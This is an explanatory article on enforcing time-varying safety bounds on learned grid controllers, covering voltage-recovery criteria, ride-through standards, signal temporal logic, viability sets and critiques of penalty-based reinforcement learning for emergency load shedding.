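# Enforcing time-varying safety bounds on learned controllers in physical systems

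## What is a time-varying safety bound, and where do such bounds come from?

A safety bound is a limit on a measurable quantity in a physical system, such as the temperature of a reactor, the distance between two cars or the voltage on a power line. Many bounds are constant, but a time-varying bound changes over time, so a reading that is acceptable now can be a violation half a second later. For example, a short circuit on a power grid pulls the voltage down immediately, and no controller can prevent that, but grid operators can require the voltage to recover to successive levels by set deadlines.

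For decades engineers have handled such emergencies with simple automatic devices. Researchers now also train neural networks to handle them, but training alone gives no assurance that a network will meet its deadlines in a new situation. Methods for providing this assurance work during training, before the controller is deployed, or while it runs.

### The controller and the system around it

The state of a system is the set of numbers that describes its condition at one instant. For a power grid, these include the angles and speeds of the generators and the voltage at every bus, which is a node where lines, generators or customers connect. Engineers give voltage in "per unit" (p.u.), as a fraction of its nominal value, so 0.9 p.u. is 90% of nominal. A controller receives measurements of the state, usually only part of it, and outputs a control action, such as disconnecting some of the demand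 at a substation. The action changes the state, the controller receives new measurements, and the cycle repeats. The controller and the system together form the closed loop. A disturbance is an outside event, such as a short circuit or a sudden change in demand, that pushes the system away from normal operation.

A learned controller is a rule, usually a neural network, whose parameters come from training instead of an engineer's formula. Grid studies usually use reinforcement learning, in which the controller acts in a simulated grid and receives a numerical score, called the reward, at each step. An algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected total reward. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, trained a controller for grid emergencies this way. Their network takes in bus voltages and outputs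 the share of load to disconnect at selected buses, up to 20% at a time. The reward falls when voltages are too low and when customers lose supply.

### Voltage recovery after a fault

When a short circuit (a "fault") occurs, circuit breakers normally isolate it within a fraction of a second. Engineers say that the fault has cleared, and the recovery clock starts then. The criterion that Vu and colleagues used for transmission systems sets three deadlines on that clock: the voltage must be back to 0.8 p.u. or more by 0.33 seconds, to 0.9 p.u. by half a second and to 0.95 p.u. by 1.5 seconds. Their formulas add a floor of 0.7 p.u. for the first third of a second, which gives a staircase:

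| Time since the fault cleared | Lowest permitted voltage |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.33 s | 0.70 p.u. |
| 0.33 to 0.5 s | 0.80 p.u. |
| 0.5 to 1.5 s | 0.90 p.u. |
| After 1.5 s | 0.95 p.u. |

A bus at 0.85 p.u. is within the bound at 0.4 seconds but outside it at 0.6 seconds, even though its voltage hasn't changed, because the floor jumps from 0.8 to 0.9 p.u. at 0.5 seconds. The voltage has to be above 0.9 by then, so a controller that waits for the jump before acting will be too late. The set of states that the bound permits at time t is called the time-varying safe set, written C(t).

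Voltage often recovers as soon as a fault clears, but electric motors can delay the recovery, especially the small compressor motors in air conditioners. The torque of such a motor falls roughly with the square of the voltage, so at 0.7 p.u. only about half of it remains. That may be too little to turn the compressor, and the motor can stall. A stalled motor draws several times its normal current. When thousands stall on one part of the grid, that current holds the voltage down, and the low voltage keeps the motors from restarting. They stay stalled until their thermal protection disconnects them, which can take many seconds. Engineers call this fault-induced delayed voltage recovery.

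Load shedding breaks the circle by disconnecting demand, which reduces the current in the lines and raises the voltage. The conventional form is under-voltage load shedding, in which relays at substations measure the local voltage and disconnect demand in steps as the voltage falls below preset thresholds. The relays are fast and need no communication links, but they don't coordinate with relays at other substations.

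### Rules about staying connected

The recovery criterion is a requirement on the grid, whereas a ride-through rule sets how long equipment attached to the grid must stay connected while voltage or frequency is abnormal. The two are easy to confuse because both usually appear as a stepped curve of voltage against time.

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The main text on ride-through is FERC's Order 909, *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025), which took effect on 28 August 2025. The order approved a definition of "Ride-through" under which a plant "remains connected and continues to operate through voltage or frequency system disturbances". It also approved a standard for wind farms,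 solar plants and batteries, which feed the grid through power electronics called inverters. An inverter can react to the grid within milliseconds. Several NERC investigations had found plants that cut their output or disconnected during disturbances when the grid needed them.

The approved standard, NERC's *Frequency and Voltage Ride-through Requirements for Inverter-based Resources*, sets minimum times for which a plant must stay on. For low voltage they are:

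| Voltage at the plant's main transformer | Most wind plants | Solar, batteries and others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 p.u. and above (up to 1.05) | no limit | no limit |
| 0.70 to under 0.90 p.u. | 3.00 s | 6.00 s |
| 0.50 to under 0.70 p.u. | 2.50 s | 3.00 s |
| 0.25 to under 0.50 p.u. | 1.20 s | 1.20 s |
| Under 0.25 p.u. | 0.16 s | 0.32 s |

Below 0.10 p.u., the plant may stop exchanging current if necessary to avoid disconnecting, but it must resume within five cycles of the voltage's return, about 0.08 seconds on a 60 Hz grid. When voltage is high, a plant must tolerate more than 1.10 p.u. for one second, and it may disconnect above 1.20 p.u.

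These times accumulate over any ten-second period. Suppose the voltage at a solar plant sits at 0.6 p.u. for two seconds, returns to normal for three, and drops to 0.6 again. The plant has already used two of its three seconds, so it may disconnect once the second dip lasts more than one second. The plant's controls must therefore track the accumulated time as well as the present voltage to decide whether disconnection is allowed. A plant may also disconnect after more than four voltage deviations in ten seconds. For frequency, the times accumulate over ten minutes. The plant must run indefinitely between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for 299 seconds outside that band, down to 57.0 Hz or up to 61.8 Hz.

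The same standard also sets a recovery deadline. Once the voltage returns to the normal band, the plant has one second to restore its real power (the power that does useful work) to the level before the disturbance, or to whatever level the wind or sunlight then allows, unless the grid's planners or operators set another target.

The two stepped voltage bounds are fairly compatible after a fault clears. A grid that meets the recovery criterion then spends at most half a second below 0.9 p.u., and the ride-through times for that band are three and six seconds. The bounds are less compatible during the fault itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) includes some simulated faults that last 0.28 seconds. A wind farm close enough to such a fault for its voltage to fall below 0.25 p.u. may lawfully disconnect after 0.16 seconds. If it does,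 the grid starts its recovery with less generation than it had before the fault.

Another gap is that owners can obtain an exemption for plants already in service if the hardware cannot comply without being physically replaced. When FERC approved the standard, it told NERC to clarify what evidence these owners must supply and to report later on how the exemptions affect reliability. The rules therefore don't justify designing an emergency controller on the assumption that every plant stays on.

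### Data centres in late 2026

Ride-through began as a concern about generators but now extends to consumers, because a large data centre can leave the grid as suddenly as a power station can. On 22 July 2026, nearly 3.9 GW of data centres in the territory of PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, switched to their own generators after a routine transmission disturbance. PJM (2026) called it the largest such transfer in its history. Unlike the loss of a power station, a sudden loss of demand leaves generation briefly in surplus, so frequency and voltage tend to rise. PJM's control centre handled the event safely, but the company described the scale and speed of such transfers as serious threats to the grid.

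Regulators were already acting. Texas's utility commission had approved ride-through rules for data centres by mid-July (DiGangi, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*, 2026). Six days before the PJM event, FERC gave NERC until 31 December to file national standards for "computational loads" (FERC, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The term covers demand from servers, storage and networking hardware (National Law Review, *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers*, 2026). NERC must also file criteria for which of these loads have to register with it (FERC, July meeting summary, 2026).

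Definitions of computational load differ slightly between bodies. NERC's draft applied to computational loads of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kV or above, and in mid-October it still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, proposed to count a site above 50 MW as computational if at least 25 MW of its demand comes from information technology (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*).

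PJM filed its rules on 16 November and proposed that they take effect on 16 January 2027. New sites of 50 MW or more would have to show compliance before they connect, and existing ones would get at least a year. PJM's system already has about 10 GW of such load, and the company forecasts additions of up to 30 GW by 2030. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC also submitted its proposal to FERC in November. As of early December 2026, Texas has approved rules, while the national standard and PJM's rules are proposals before FERC.

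In an emergency, a load-shedding controller decides how much demand to disconnect based on the demand expected to be on the grid. If several gigawatts disconnect on their own in the same second, the controller may shed customers in addition to the load already lost.

### Three kinds of time-varying bound

Moving limits also arise outside grids. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs a 60-metre gap if its cruise control keeps two seconds behind the car in front. If another car merges 35 metres ahead, the merge makes the gap too short, and braking hard enough to restore it at once would endanger the traffic behind. A sensible requirement therefore gives the car time to restore the gap. If the car drives 2.5 metres per second slower than the one in front, it gains the missing 25 metres in ten seconds.

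A parked electric car is a second example. Its battery must reach a target charge by the time the owner leaves. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists this constraint among the standard ones for charging controllers. The battery doesn't have to be full at midnight, but the lowest charge from which the charger can still reach the target rises as the departure time approaches.

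Such bounds differ in how much a designer can know in advance:

- **Bounds fixed by a schedule.** The charging deadline is one. Its level and its timing are known from the start, so a controller can plan for the whole of it.
- **Bounds started by an event.** Voltage recovery is one, and so is the one-second deadline for restoring a plant's power. The designer knows the shape of the staircase but not when the clock will start, or what state the system will be in when it does.
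- **Bounds that follow a changing environment.** A robot that must keep clear of people walking about has a forbidden zone that moves as they do. Here even the shape is unknown beforehand, and the designer has to rely on a forecast or on an assumed limit to how fast people move.

Real requirements can combine these sources. The merging car is an event, but the distance the controller must restore also depends on speeds that keep changing. The source matters because a guarantee can only be as good as what we know about the bound. If the bound follows a schedule, we can check every future moment. If an event changes it, we have to check every state the event might leave the system in, and if it depends on a changing environment, we have to check every way the surroundings might move.

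### Why use a learned controller at all?

Relays with fixed thresholds are cheap, fast and easy to inspect, but each acts alone. A voltage dip spreads across neighbouring substations, so several relays can respond to the same problem and each disconnect a block of customers when one block would have been enough. Relays acting alone can also fail to restore the voltage. In a simulated 39-bus grid, Vu and colleagues applied a 0.08-second fault and found that relay-based load shedding did not bring the voltage at one bus back as required, while a learned controller did. This was a single test case, and in other tests the same kind of controller missed recovery deadlines when it was trained without a special safety measure.

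A central computer could in principle calculate the best response from a model of the grid, but the model is often inaccurate. Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control* that local distribution grids change as operators reconfigure networks, equipment ages, and line properties shift with temperature and humidity. Reinforcement learning does not need explicit equations for the grid because it learns from the results of actions. In practice those results nearly always come from a simulator, which is itself a model, so reinforcement learning reduces the dependence on a model but doesn't remove it. A trained network is also fast, because it produces its answer in one pass, while an optimisation program would have to solve a new problem at each step.

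Shi and colleagues, however, describe the lack of a stability guarantee as one of the biggest hurdles to using reinforcement learning in power systems, because stability must hold even in the worst case, and a controller that behaves well on its training data may still fail in a case outside that data.

Real deployments are consistent with that. Su and colleagues collected the publicly documented uses of reinforcement learning in power and energy systems and found them in low-risk, small-scale settings. One system tunes four gas turbines for the Dubai utility DEWA. Another adjusts combustion in four coal-fired plants in China, where trials raised efficiency by at most about half a percent. Several control cooling in buildings, including Google's data centres, where the software takes readings every five minutes and a local control system verifies each action before carrying it out. Five minutes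 is about nine hundred times the first deadline in the voltage recovery criterion. None of the listed deployments sheds load after a fault.

The reviewers do not recommend it yet either. They consider safe reinforcement learning promising for routine voltage and frequency regulation, but ill-suited to relay protection and ultra-fast emergency control, because training cannot cover every fault and a response may come too late. According to their figures, emergency control can require a response within 100 to 300 milliseconds. The recovery criterion allows 330 milliseconds for voltage to reach 0.8 p.u., and measurement, communication, the network's own calculation and load switching must all fit within that time.

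## How is a bound that changes with time written as a safe set?

A table of voltage levels and deadlines is easy to read, but an algorithm needs something it can test a state against. The usual approach is to choose a function h(x,t) of the state x and the time t that is zero or positive when the state is acceptable and negative when it isn't. The safe set at time t is then

C(t) = {x : h(x,t) ≥ 0}.

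*Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (Das, Choudhury and Jagtap, 2025) defines its moving safe sets with a function h that is zero on the boundary of the set and positive in its interior. For voltage recovery, a natural h is the lowest bus voltage minus the voltage floor at that moment. In the earlier example of a bus at 0.85 p.u., h is 0.05 at 0.4 seconds and −0.05 at 0.6 seconds.

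Vu and colleagues write the criterion as a list of sets, one per interval. Each set contains the states in which every bus voltage is at or above that interval's floor. Their function for the first interval is 0.4² − (V − 1.1)², evaluated at the bus where the function is lowest. It is nonnegative when V is between 0.7 and 1.5 p.u. In later intervals, the lower limit follows the staircase and the upper limit stays at 1.5. The recovery criterion has no upper limit, and the 1.5 limit is loose, since the ride-through standard lets plants disconnect above 1.20 p.u. A controller that shed too much load and pushed the voltage to 1.3 p.u. would still meet that limit.

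### Time as part of the state

Many tools for safe sets assume that the set does not change with time. They become usable here once the state includes a clock τ that advances one second per second. The enlarged state is the pair (x, τ), and the set of pairs with h(x,τ) ≥ 0 is fixed. On a plot of voltage against time, the staircase is a fixed shape, and the system moves to the right at constant speed and must not drop below it.

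*Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (Fisac, Chen and colleagues, 2014) builds such a set by stacking the sets for all moments along a time axis. In a reach-avoid problem, a controller has to bring a system into a target set without leaving a constraint set on the way, and here both sets may move. If the states are computed on a grid with 100 points per dimension, adding time as a dimension means 100 times as many points. The paper's method handles moving sets without adding that dimension to the grid.

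Their stacked set has to be closed, meaning that it contains its own edges, so it determines which floor applies at the instant of a jump. A voltage of 0.75 p.u. is inside the set at every moment before 0.33 seconds, so the set must also contain it at 0.33 seconds, and the floor of 0.8 applies only afterwards. Which floor applies at that instant makes no difference for a voltage that changes continuously.

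Jumps cause more trouble for h itself, because voltage minus floor suddenly drops by 0.1 at 0.33 seconds. Fisac and colleagues point out that one can always use the distance to the edge of the stacked set instead, measured across voltage and time together. If one second counts as much as one p.u., a voltage of 0.75 at 0.32 seconds is 0.05 above the floor but only 0.01 from the edge, because 0.75 is outside the set 0.01 seconds later. This distance shrinks gradually as a deadline approaches.

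### Timers and second faults

The recovery clock starts only when a fault clears, so the extra state is a timer that resets to zero each time that happens and then counts up. A second variable records whether a fault is present.

The controller also needs the timer, because at 0.85 p.u. it has plenty of time 0.1 seconds after clearance and almost none at 0.45 seconds. For their 39-bus tests, Vu and colleagues list the voltages at four buses and the share of load remaining at three as inputs, but no timer. A network with those inputs and no memory of earlier ones can respond to the time only indirectly, through the voltage and the load it has already shed.

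The written criterion may not specify how to treat a second fault. Faults can repeat, for instance when a breaker automatically reconnects a line that is still short-circuited. Suppose the second fault starts 0.4 seconds after the first one cleared and lasts 0.1 seconds.

If the second clearance resets the timer, the floor goes back to 0.7 p.u. and every deadline moves half a second later. But if faults kept clearing every 0.3 seconds, the timer would never reach 0.33 seconds and the floor would stay at 0.7 indefinitely. The designer could instead start a second timer, keep the first one running, and enforce both staircases. Repeated faults could then no longer hold the floor at 0.7, but the requirement would usually be impossible to meet, because the second short circuit pulls the voltage below the first staircase's floor.

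The ride-through standard uses a third method and adds up the time a plant has spent at low voltage over the last ten seconds. A single timer can't track this total, because each moment of low voltage drops out once it is ten seconds old. The state therefore has to include a record of those ten seconds.

Each training simulation in the 39-bus study has one fault, so the study's formulas don't specify whether a second fault should reset the timer. If it does, motors that stalled after the first fault are still stalled when the timer returns to zero, so the second recovery must meet the same deadlines from a worse starting point.

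### The criterion in signal temporal logic

Lists of sets become awkward once a requirement involves triggers and several timers. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Ničković, 2004) introduced a language for such cases, now known as signal temporal logic (STL). It extends an existing logic for real-time systems with true-or-false statements about continuous signals, such as "V ≥ 0.9".

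Temporal operators specify when these statements must hold. "Always[a,b] φ" is true at time t if the statement φ holds at every moment from t + a to t + b. "Eventually[a,b] φ" is true if φ holds at at least one moment in that window. The two operators can be nested. Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* gives an example of a recovery window. After a trigger, the absolute value of a signal x must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. In STL, each rise of the trigger implies eventually[0,600] always[0,300] (|x| < 1).

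With V for the lowest bus voltage, time zero at clearance and T for the end of the recording, the voltage criterion becomes:

```
always[0, 0.33]    (V ≥ 0.70)
and always[0.33, 0.5]  (V ≥ 0.80)
and always[0.5, 1.5]   (V ≥ 0.90)
and always[1.5, T]     (V ≥ 0.95)
```

"Eventually" would be the wrong operator here, although wording like "return to 0.9 within half a second" suggests it. The formula eventually[0,0.5] (V ≥ 0.9) is true even if the voltage reaches 0.9 at 0.3 seconds and then falls back to 0.8.

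To cover every fault, the designer adds a trigger: always, if a fault clears, then the four lines hold from that moment. This has a side effect that is easy to miss. Each clearance starts its own copy of the four lines and nothing cancels the earlier copies, so the formula enforces both staircases after a second fault. A designer who wants the reset rule has to write it in, using STL's "until" operator. "φ until[a,b] ψ" means that ψ holds at some moment in the window and φ holds up to then. With N for "no fault is present", the third line changes to

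not (N until[0.5, 1.5] (N and V < 0.9)).

The bracketed part describes a voltage below 0.9 p.u. inside the window with no new fault up to that moment, which is the only case the reset rule should forbid. The other lines change in the same way.

Standard STL has no operator for adding up time, so it doesn't suit the ten-second rule for ride-through. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator that counts the time steps at which a statement is true and compares the total with a threshold. This operator can express the requirement that a solar plant may disconnect only if its voltage has spent more than three seconds between 0.5 and 0.7 p.u. within a ten-second period.

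### Scoring a voltage trace

An STL formula is either true or false for a given recording, but engineers usually also want to know by what margin the recording satisfies or violates it. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) showed why in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, using a close relative of STL. Two of their signals satisfy the requirement that any drop below −10 is followed within two time units by a rise above 10, but one satisfies it so narrowly that a little added noise makes it fail.

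A robustness score is positive when a signal satisfies a formula and negative when it doesn't. For a basic statement such as V ≥ 0.9, the score is V − 0.9. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest score in its time window, and "eventually" takes the highest.

Here is a short invented trace:

| Time since clearance | Voltage (p.u.) | Floor (p.u.) | Margin |
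|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 s | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 s | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 s | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 s | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 1.50 s | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 2.00 s | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

At 0.33, 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, two lines of the formula overlap, and the table shows the stricter floor. The four lines score 0.04, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.02. Because they are joined by "and", the trace gets the lowest score, 0.01. If the voltage at 0.5 seconds were 0.88 instead of 0.91, the score would be −0.02, even if the rest of the recovery were better.

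Fainekos and Pappas proved that any signal that always differs from the original by less than the original's score gets the same verdict. A voltmeter error of up to 0.005 p.u. therefore can't have turned a failure into this pass, but an error of 0.02 p.u. could have.

The guarantee covers errors in voltage but not in timing. If the voltage rises in a straight line between samples, this trace reaches 0.9 p.u. about 0.03 seconds before the deadline, so the same recovery starting 0.03 seconds later would fail.

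The score also depends on when the voltage is sampled. Suppose the voltage can change by up to 0.4 p.u. per second in either direction. It could dip to about 0.86 between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds and recover without the dip appearing in the table. Fainekos and Pappas derived conditions under which a score computed from samples is valid for the continuous signal. The main one is that the signal can't move by more than the score between samples. Here, samples 0.05 seconds apart, with one at each deadline, would be enough, because every moment would be within 0.025 seconds of a sample and the voltage can move by at most 0.01 p.u. in that time.

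### A smooth lower curve

Some control methods need to know how fast h changes, which rules out a floor with jumps. Das and colleagues require a differentiable function for this reason. The designer can replace the staircase with a smooth curve that never lies below it, so that any voltage above the curve also meets the criterion. One such curve is

ℓ(t) = 0.96 − 0.26e^(−3t).

The lower voltage bound ℓ(t) starts at 0.70 p.u., rises to 0.863 at 0.33 seconds, 0.902 at 0.5 seconds and 0.957 at 1.5 seconds, and levels off at 0.96. The safe set at time t is the set of voltages V that satisfy V ≥ ℓ(t).

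The curve excludes some recoveries that meet the criterion. It has to rise before each jump to be high enough when the jump comes, so it is stricter than the criterion between jumps. The trace in the table satisfies all four lines of the STL formula, but at 0.2 seconds its voltage is 0.80 p.u., below the curve's 0.817. A designer can fit the curve more closely to the staircase by making it rise steeply just before each deadline, but then the voltage has to rise just as steeply to stay above it.

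Das and colleagues automate this kind of construction for robots. They search for a "spatiotemporal tube", a ball whose centre and radius change smoothly over time, in which every path satisfies a given STL formula. In one example, a wheeled robot must reach a target within six seconds and avoid an obstacle throughout. The tube follows one route around the obstacle and excludes other routes that would also satisfy the formula. To make the search finite, they check a limited number of sample points and require a margin large enough to cover the gaps between them.

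### Staying inside the set

All three forms describe where the state may be. None of them guarantees that the system can stay there.

A set is forward invariant if a closed loop that starts inside it stays inside. For a moving set, a state that starts in C(0) must be in C(t) at every later time t in the period of interest. Forward invariance depends on the controller as well as the set, so retraining the network can make a set lose it. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, distinguish it from control invariance, which only requires that every state in the set has some permitted control action that keeps the system in the set. Whether a set has this weaker property depends on the physical system and its actuators. Under a particular trained network, the system may still leave a control-invariant set, even though a good enough controller could keep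 it inside.

A system can also satisfy its constraints now but be unable to satisfy them later. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) illustrates this with a robot driving straight at a wall. At speed v and maximum braking a, the robot needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If it can brake at 2 m/s² and is two metres from the wall, then at 2 m/s it needs one metre and can stop in time, but at 3 m/s it needs 2.25 metres and will hit the wall. Under a bound on position alone, both cases count as equally safe.

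Viability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies which states still have a safe future. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* defines the viability kernel of a set as the starting states from which at least one path stays in the set forever, and also defines a version for a limited time. *Temporal viability regulation for control affine systems* (2018) extends the idea to sets that change with time. For voltage recovery, the viable set contains the states from which some permitted control can still meet the present floor and every later one.

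### The viable set after a fault

The viable set is easy to compute in a simple model where the voltage can rise by at most 0.2 p.u. per second, whatever the controller does. Real recoveries are less regular because load shedding and stalled motors change the rate.

Suppose the voltage is 0.75 p.u. just after clearance, which satisfies the first floor of 0.7. Rising at its maximum rate of 0.2 p.u. per second, it reaches 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.816 at 0.33 seconds, which satisfies the second floor. At 0.5 seconds it has reached only 0.85, below the floor of 0.9, so no controller could have avoided the violation.

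To find the lowest starting voltage that works, take each floor and subtract the most the voltage can gain before that floor applies:

max(0.7, 0.8 − 0.066, 0.9 − 0.1, 0.95 − 0.3) = 0.80.

The half-second deadline decides the answer. A voltage between 0.70 and 0.80 p.u. at clearance is inside the safe set and certain to leave it. The same calculation works at any later moment:

| Time since clearance | Floor (p.u.) | Lowest viable voltage (p.u.) |
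|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 s | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 s | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 s | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 s | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.4 s | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| After 1.5 s | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the 0.75 case, an alarm that compares the voltage with the floor at each moment would stay silent for half a second, although the outcome was already determined at clearance. An alarm based on the last column would go off immediately.

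The lowest viable voltage at clearance depends heavily on control authority, meaning how fast the actuators can move the system towards safety. If they can raise the voltage by 0.3 p.u. per second instead of 0.2, the minimum falls to 0.75 p.u. and the case that failed before just succeeds. Delay raises the minimum. At 0.2 p.u. per second, if the voltage stays flat for the first 0.1 seconds while measurements and commands travel, it has only 0.4 seconds to climb and must start at 0.82 p.u. or higher.

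The smooth curve from earlier initially climbs at 0.78 p.u. per second, nearly four times as fast as the voltage can, so a voltage that starts on the curve immediately falls below it. The last column of the table is also a lower curve, and it is the least strict one that a controller with this much authority can keep the voltage above. A realistic grid model has no such short formula, so engineers compute the viable set numerically, for example with Hamilton-Jacobi methods.

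A bound that moves with the surroundings creates the same kind of trap. In one example that Fisac and colleagues computed, a square obstacle moves down a plane at twice the vehicle's top speed. The vehicle can't get out of the way in time if it starts within a triangular region directly ahead of the obstacle. The square is 0.2 units wide, and the triangle extends about 0.17 units ahead of it.

Two details of their formulation matter for voltage recovery. They treat disturbances as an opponent's moves, and a state counts as winning only if the controller can succeed against every move. If the opponent can react to the controller's current action, the winning set may shrink but cannot grow. Their main formulation also stops checking the constraints once the system reaches its target. If the target were 0.95 p.u., a voltage that reached it after one second and then fell to 0.85 p.u. would count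 as a success. The recovery criterion therefore needs their alternative formulation, which checks the constraints for the whole period.

### What measured voltages leave out

The voltage is the whole state in the simple model but only a small part of it in a real grid, where the controller receives measurements of only some of the voltages. Vu and colleagues define their safe sets on the full state, then use the same symbol for the measured quantities, which they acknowledge is a "slight abuse of notations". Operators can't measure everything, so substituting measurements for the full state is hard to avoid, but it weakens the requirement.

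Part of the loss is coverage. The controller for the 39-bus system receives voltages from four buses, so a check limited to those four could miss a voltage that stays low at another bus.

Measured voltages also don't determine whether a grid can meet the next voltage floor, although they are enough to decide whether its buses meet the current one. Suppose every bus in two grids is at 0.82 p.u. just after a fault is cleared. In the first grid, the air-conditioner motors are still turning and the voltage can rise by 0.4 p.u. per second. In the second, many have stalled and it can rise by only 0.05 p.u. per second. The lowest viable voltage is 0.70 p.u. in the first grid and 0.875 p.u. in the second, so 0.82 p.u. is high enough in the first but too low in the second.

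A cautious designer can accept a reading as viable only if every hidden state consistent with it is viable. In this example, the controller would have to treat anything below 0.875 as an emergency, and it would disconnect customers in the first grid unnecessarily. The alternative is to estimate the hidden state from recent measurements, since a voltage that is already climbing suggests that the motors are turning. Schoellig and colleagues describe learning from such partial measurements as particularly challenging, and many of the methods they review assume that the full state is available. Estimation also takes time, and watching the slope for 0.1 seconds takes a fifth of the half-second in which the voltage has to reach 0.9.

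## Can a controller be trained to respect the bound?

The most direct way to train a controller to respect a moving voltage floor is to put the floor in the reward. Researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory published two methods for doing this in 2020 and 2021. Both worked in the few published tests, but neither guarantees that the controller will meet a deadline. Other researchers have built guarantees into the controller's neural network, but most of these cover only eventual recovery, not recovery by a deadline.

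### Two ways to put the floor in the reward

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) starts from a reward that already includes the staircase. At each time step, the reward is reduced for every bus below the current floor, in proportion to the shortfall, and for the load disconnected. It is also reduced if the controller tries to shed load at a bus that has none left. If any bus is still below 0.95 p.u. four seconds after the fault clears, the reward for that step is −1000. A controller can still earn a higher reward by accepting a small shortfall to keep a lot of load connected.

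The 2021 method adds a steeper penalty near the floor. For each bus, Vu and colleagues deduct a multiple of

1/(V − floor)²,

where the floor is the current step of the staircase. A bus 0.05 p.u. above the floor contributes 400, and a bus 0.01 above it contributes 10,000.

The 2020 method builds the bound into the reward using a Lagrangian multiplier, a standard technique for handling constraints. It adds the term λf, where f is the safety function from the previous section (positive inside the safe set, negative outside) and λ is a weight. After each training round, the algorithm doubles λ if any simulation violated the bound and halves it otherwise. The researchers describe this rule as a simpler, heuristic substitute for finding the best λ by gradient descent.

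### The training loop

Both methods train the network by random search. The network starts with small random weights, and each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw a set of random directions, each of which specifies a small change to every weight in the network.
2. For each direction, make two copies of the network, one shifted along the direction and one shifted the opposite way.
3. Run each copy through several simulated faults and average its total rewards.
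4. Rank the directions by the better of their two averages and keep the best few.
5. Move the weights along each of these directions, in proportion to the difference between its two averages.

The weights move toward the copy with the higher average, so if the forward copy averages −500 and the backward copy −700, they move forward. The step size shrinks over time, and in the Lagrangian version each round ends with the update to λ. The method does not require differentiating the grid simulator, and the simulations can run in parallel.

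The penalty version uses a long short-term memory network, which carries information from one time step to the next. The inputs don't include a timer, so this memory is the controller's only direct way to track how long ago the fault cleared.

### The 39-bus test

The researchers trained the controller on nine scenarios in a standard test grid with 39 buses and ten generators. Each scenario combined one of three fault locations (bus 4, 15 or 21) with one of three durations (0, 0.15 or 0.28 seconds). The three zero-second scenarios had no fault, so training covered only six distinct faults. At each step the controller could disconnect up to 20% of the initial load at each of buses 4, 7 and 18.

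They then applied a 0.15-second fault at bus 4, which was one of the training scenarios. Under the controller trained without either safety term, buses 7, 8 and 18 were still below 0.9 p.u. half a second after the fault cleared, and buses 8 and 18 were below 0.95 p.u. at 1.5 seconds. With either safety term, all four monitored buses met every deadline. In a second test, with a fault of the same length at bus 7 that was not a training scenario, both controllers trained with a safety term again recovered better than the one trained without.

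Vu and colleagues compared fixed-rule relays with the standard learned controller on a third fault, which lasted 0.08 seconds at bus 3. They found that the relays failed to restore the voltage at bus 4 and that the learned controller succeeded. They did not show how the safe versions performed on that fault.

The evidence for the safe versions therefore comes from tests on two faults. A controller that failed on half of all faults would pass two randomly chosen tests one time in four. Neither test used the 0.28-second duration, which the researchers describe as causing a severe disturbance. The papers also compare voltages but don't report how much load each version shed in total, so some of the improvement may have come from disconnecting more customers.

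### Does the penalty rule out violations?

Vu and colleagues argue that a trained controller respects the bound "almost surely", meaning with probability one. They reason that training keeps the expected reward from falling to minus infinity, so the penalty must be finite with probability one. Since the penalty would be infinite if the voltage crossed the floor, they conclude that the voltage almost surely never crosses it.

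The last step fails because the penalty is infinite only when the voltage is exactly at the floor, and a simulator calculates the voltage only at separate moments. Suppose the floor is 0.90 p.u. and the voltage is 0.91 at one moment and 0.89 at the next. The penalty is 10,000 both times, so the total is still finite even though the voltage has crossed the floor.

The floor can also jump past the voltage. These are the penalties for one bus just before and just after the half-second deadline:

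| Voltage (p.u.) | Just before, floor 0.80 | Just after, floor 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 44 | 400 |
| 0.91 | 83 | 10,000 |
| 0.85 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.82 | 2,500 | 156 |

The penalty at 0.85 p.u. is 400 both before and after the deadline, although that voltage violates the bound only afterward. Finer time steps would not fix this, because the floor jumps directly from 0.80 to 0.90 p.u.

The argument would also prove too much. All it assumes about the controller is that its expected reward is finite, so it would apply equally to a controller that never sheds any load. But the researchers' simulation without emergency control violates the recovery criterion by a wide margin.

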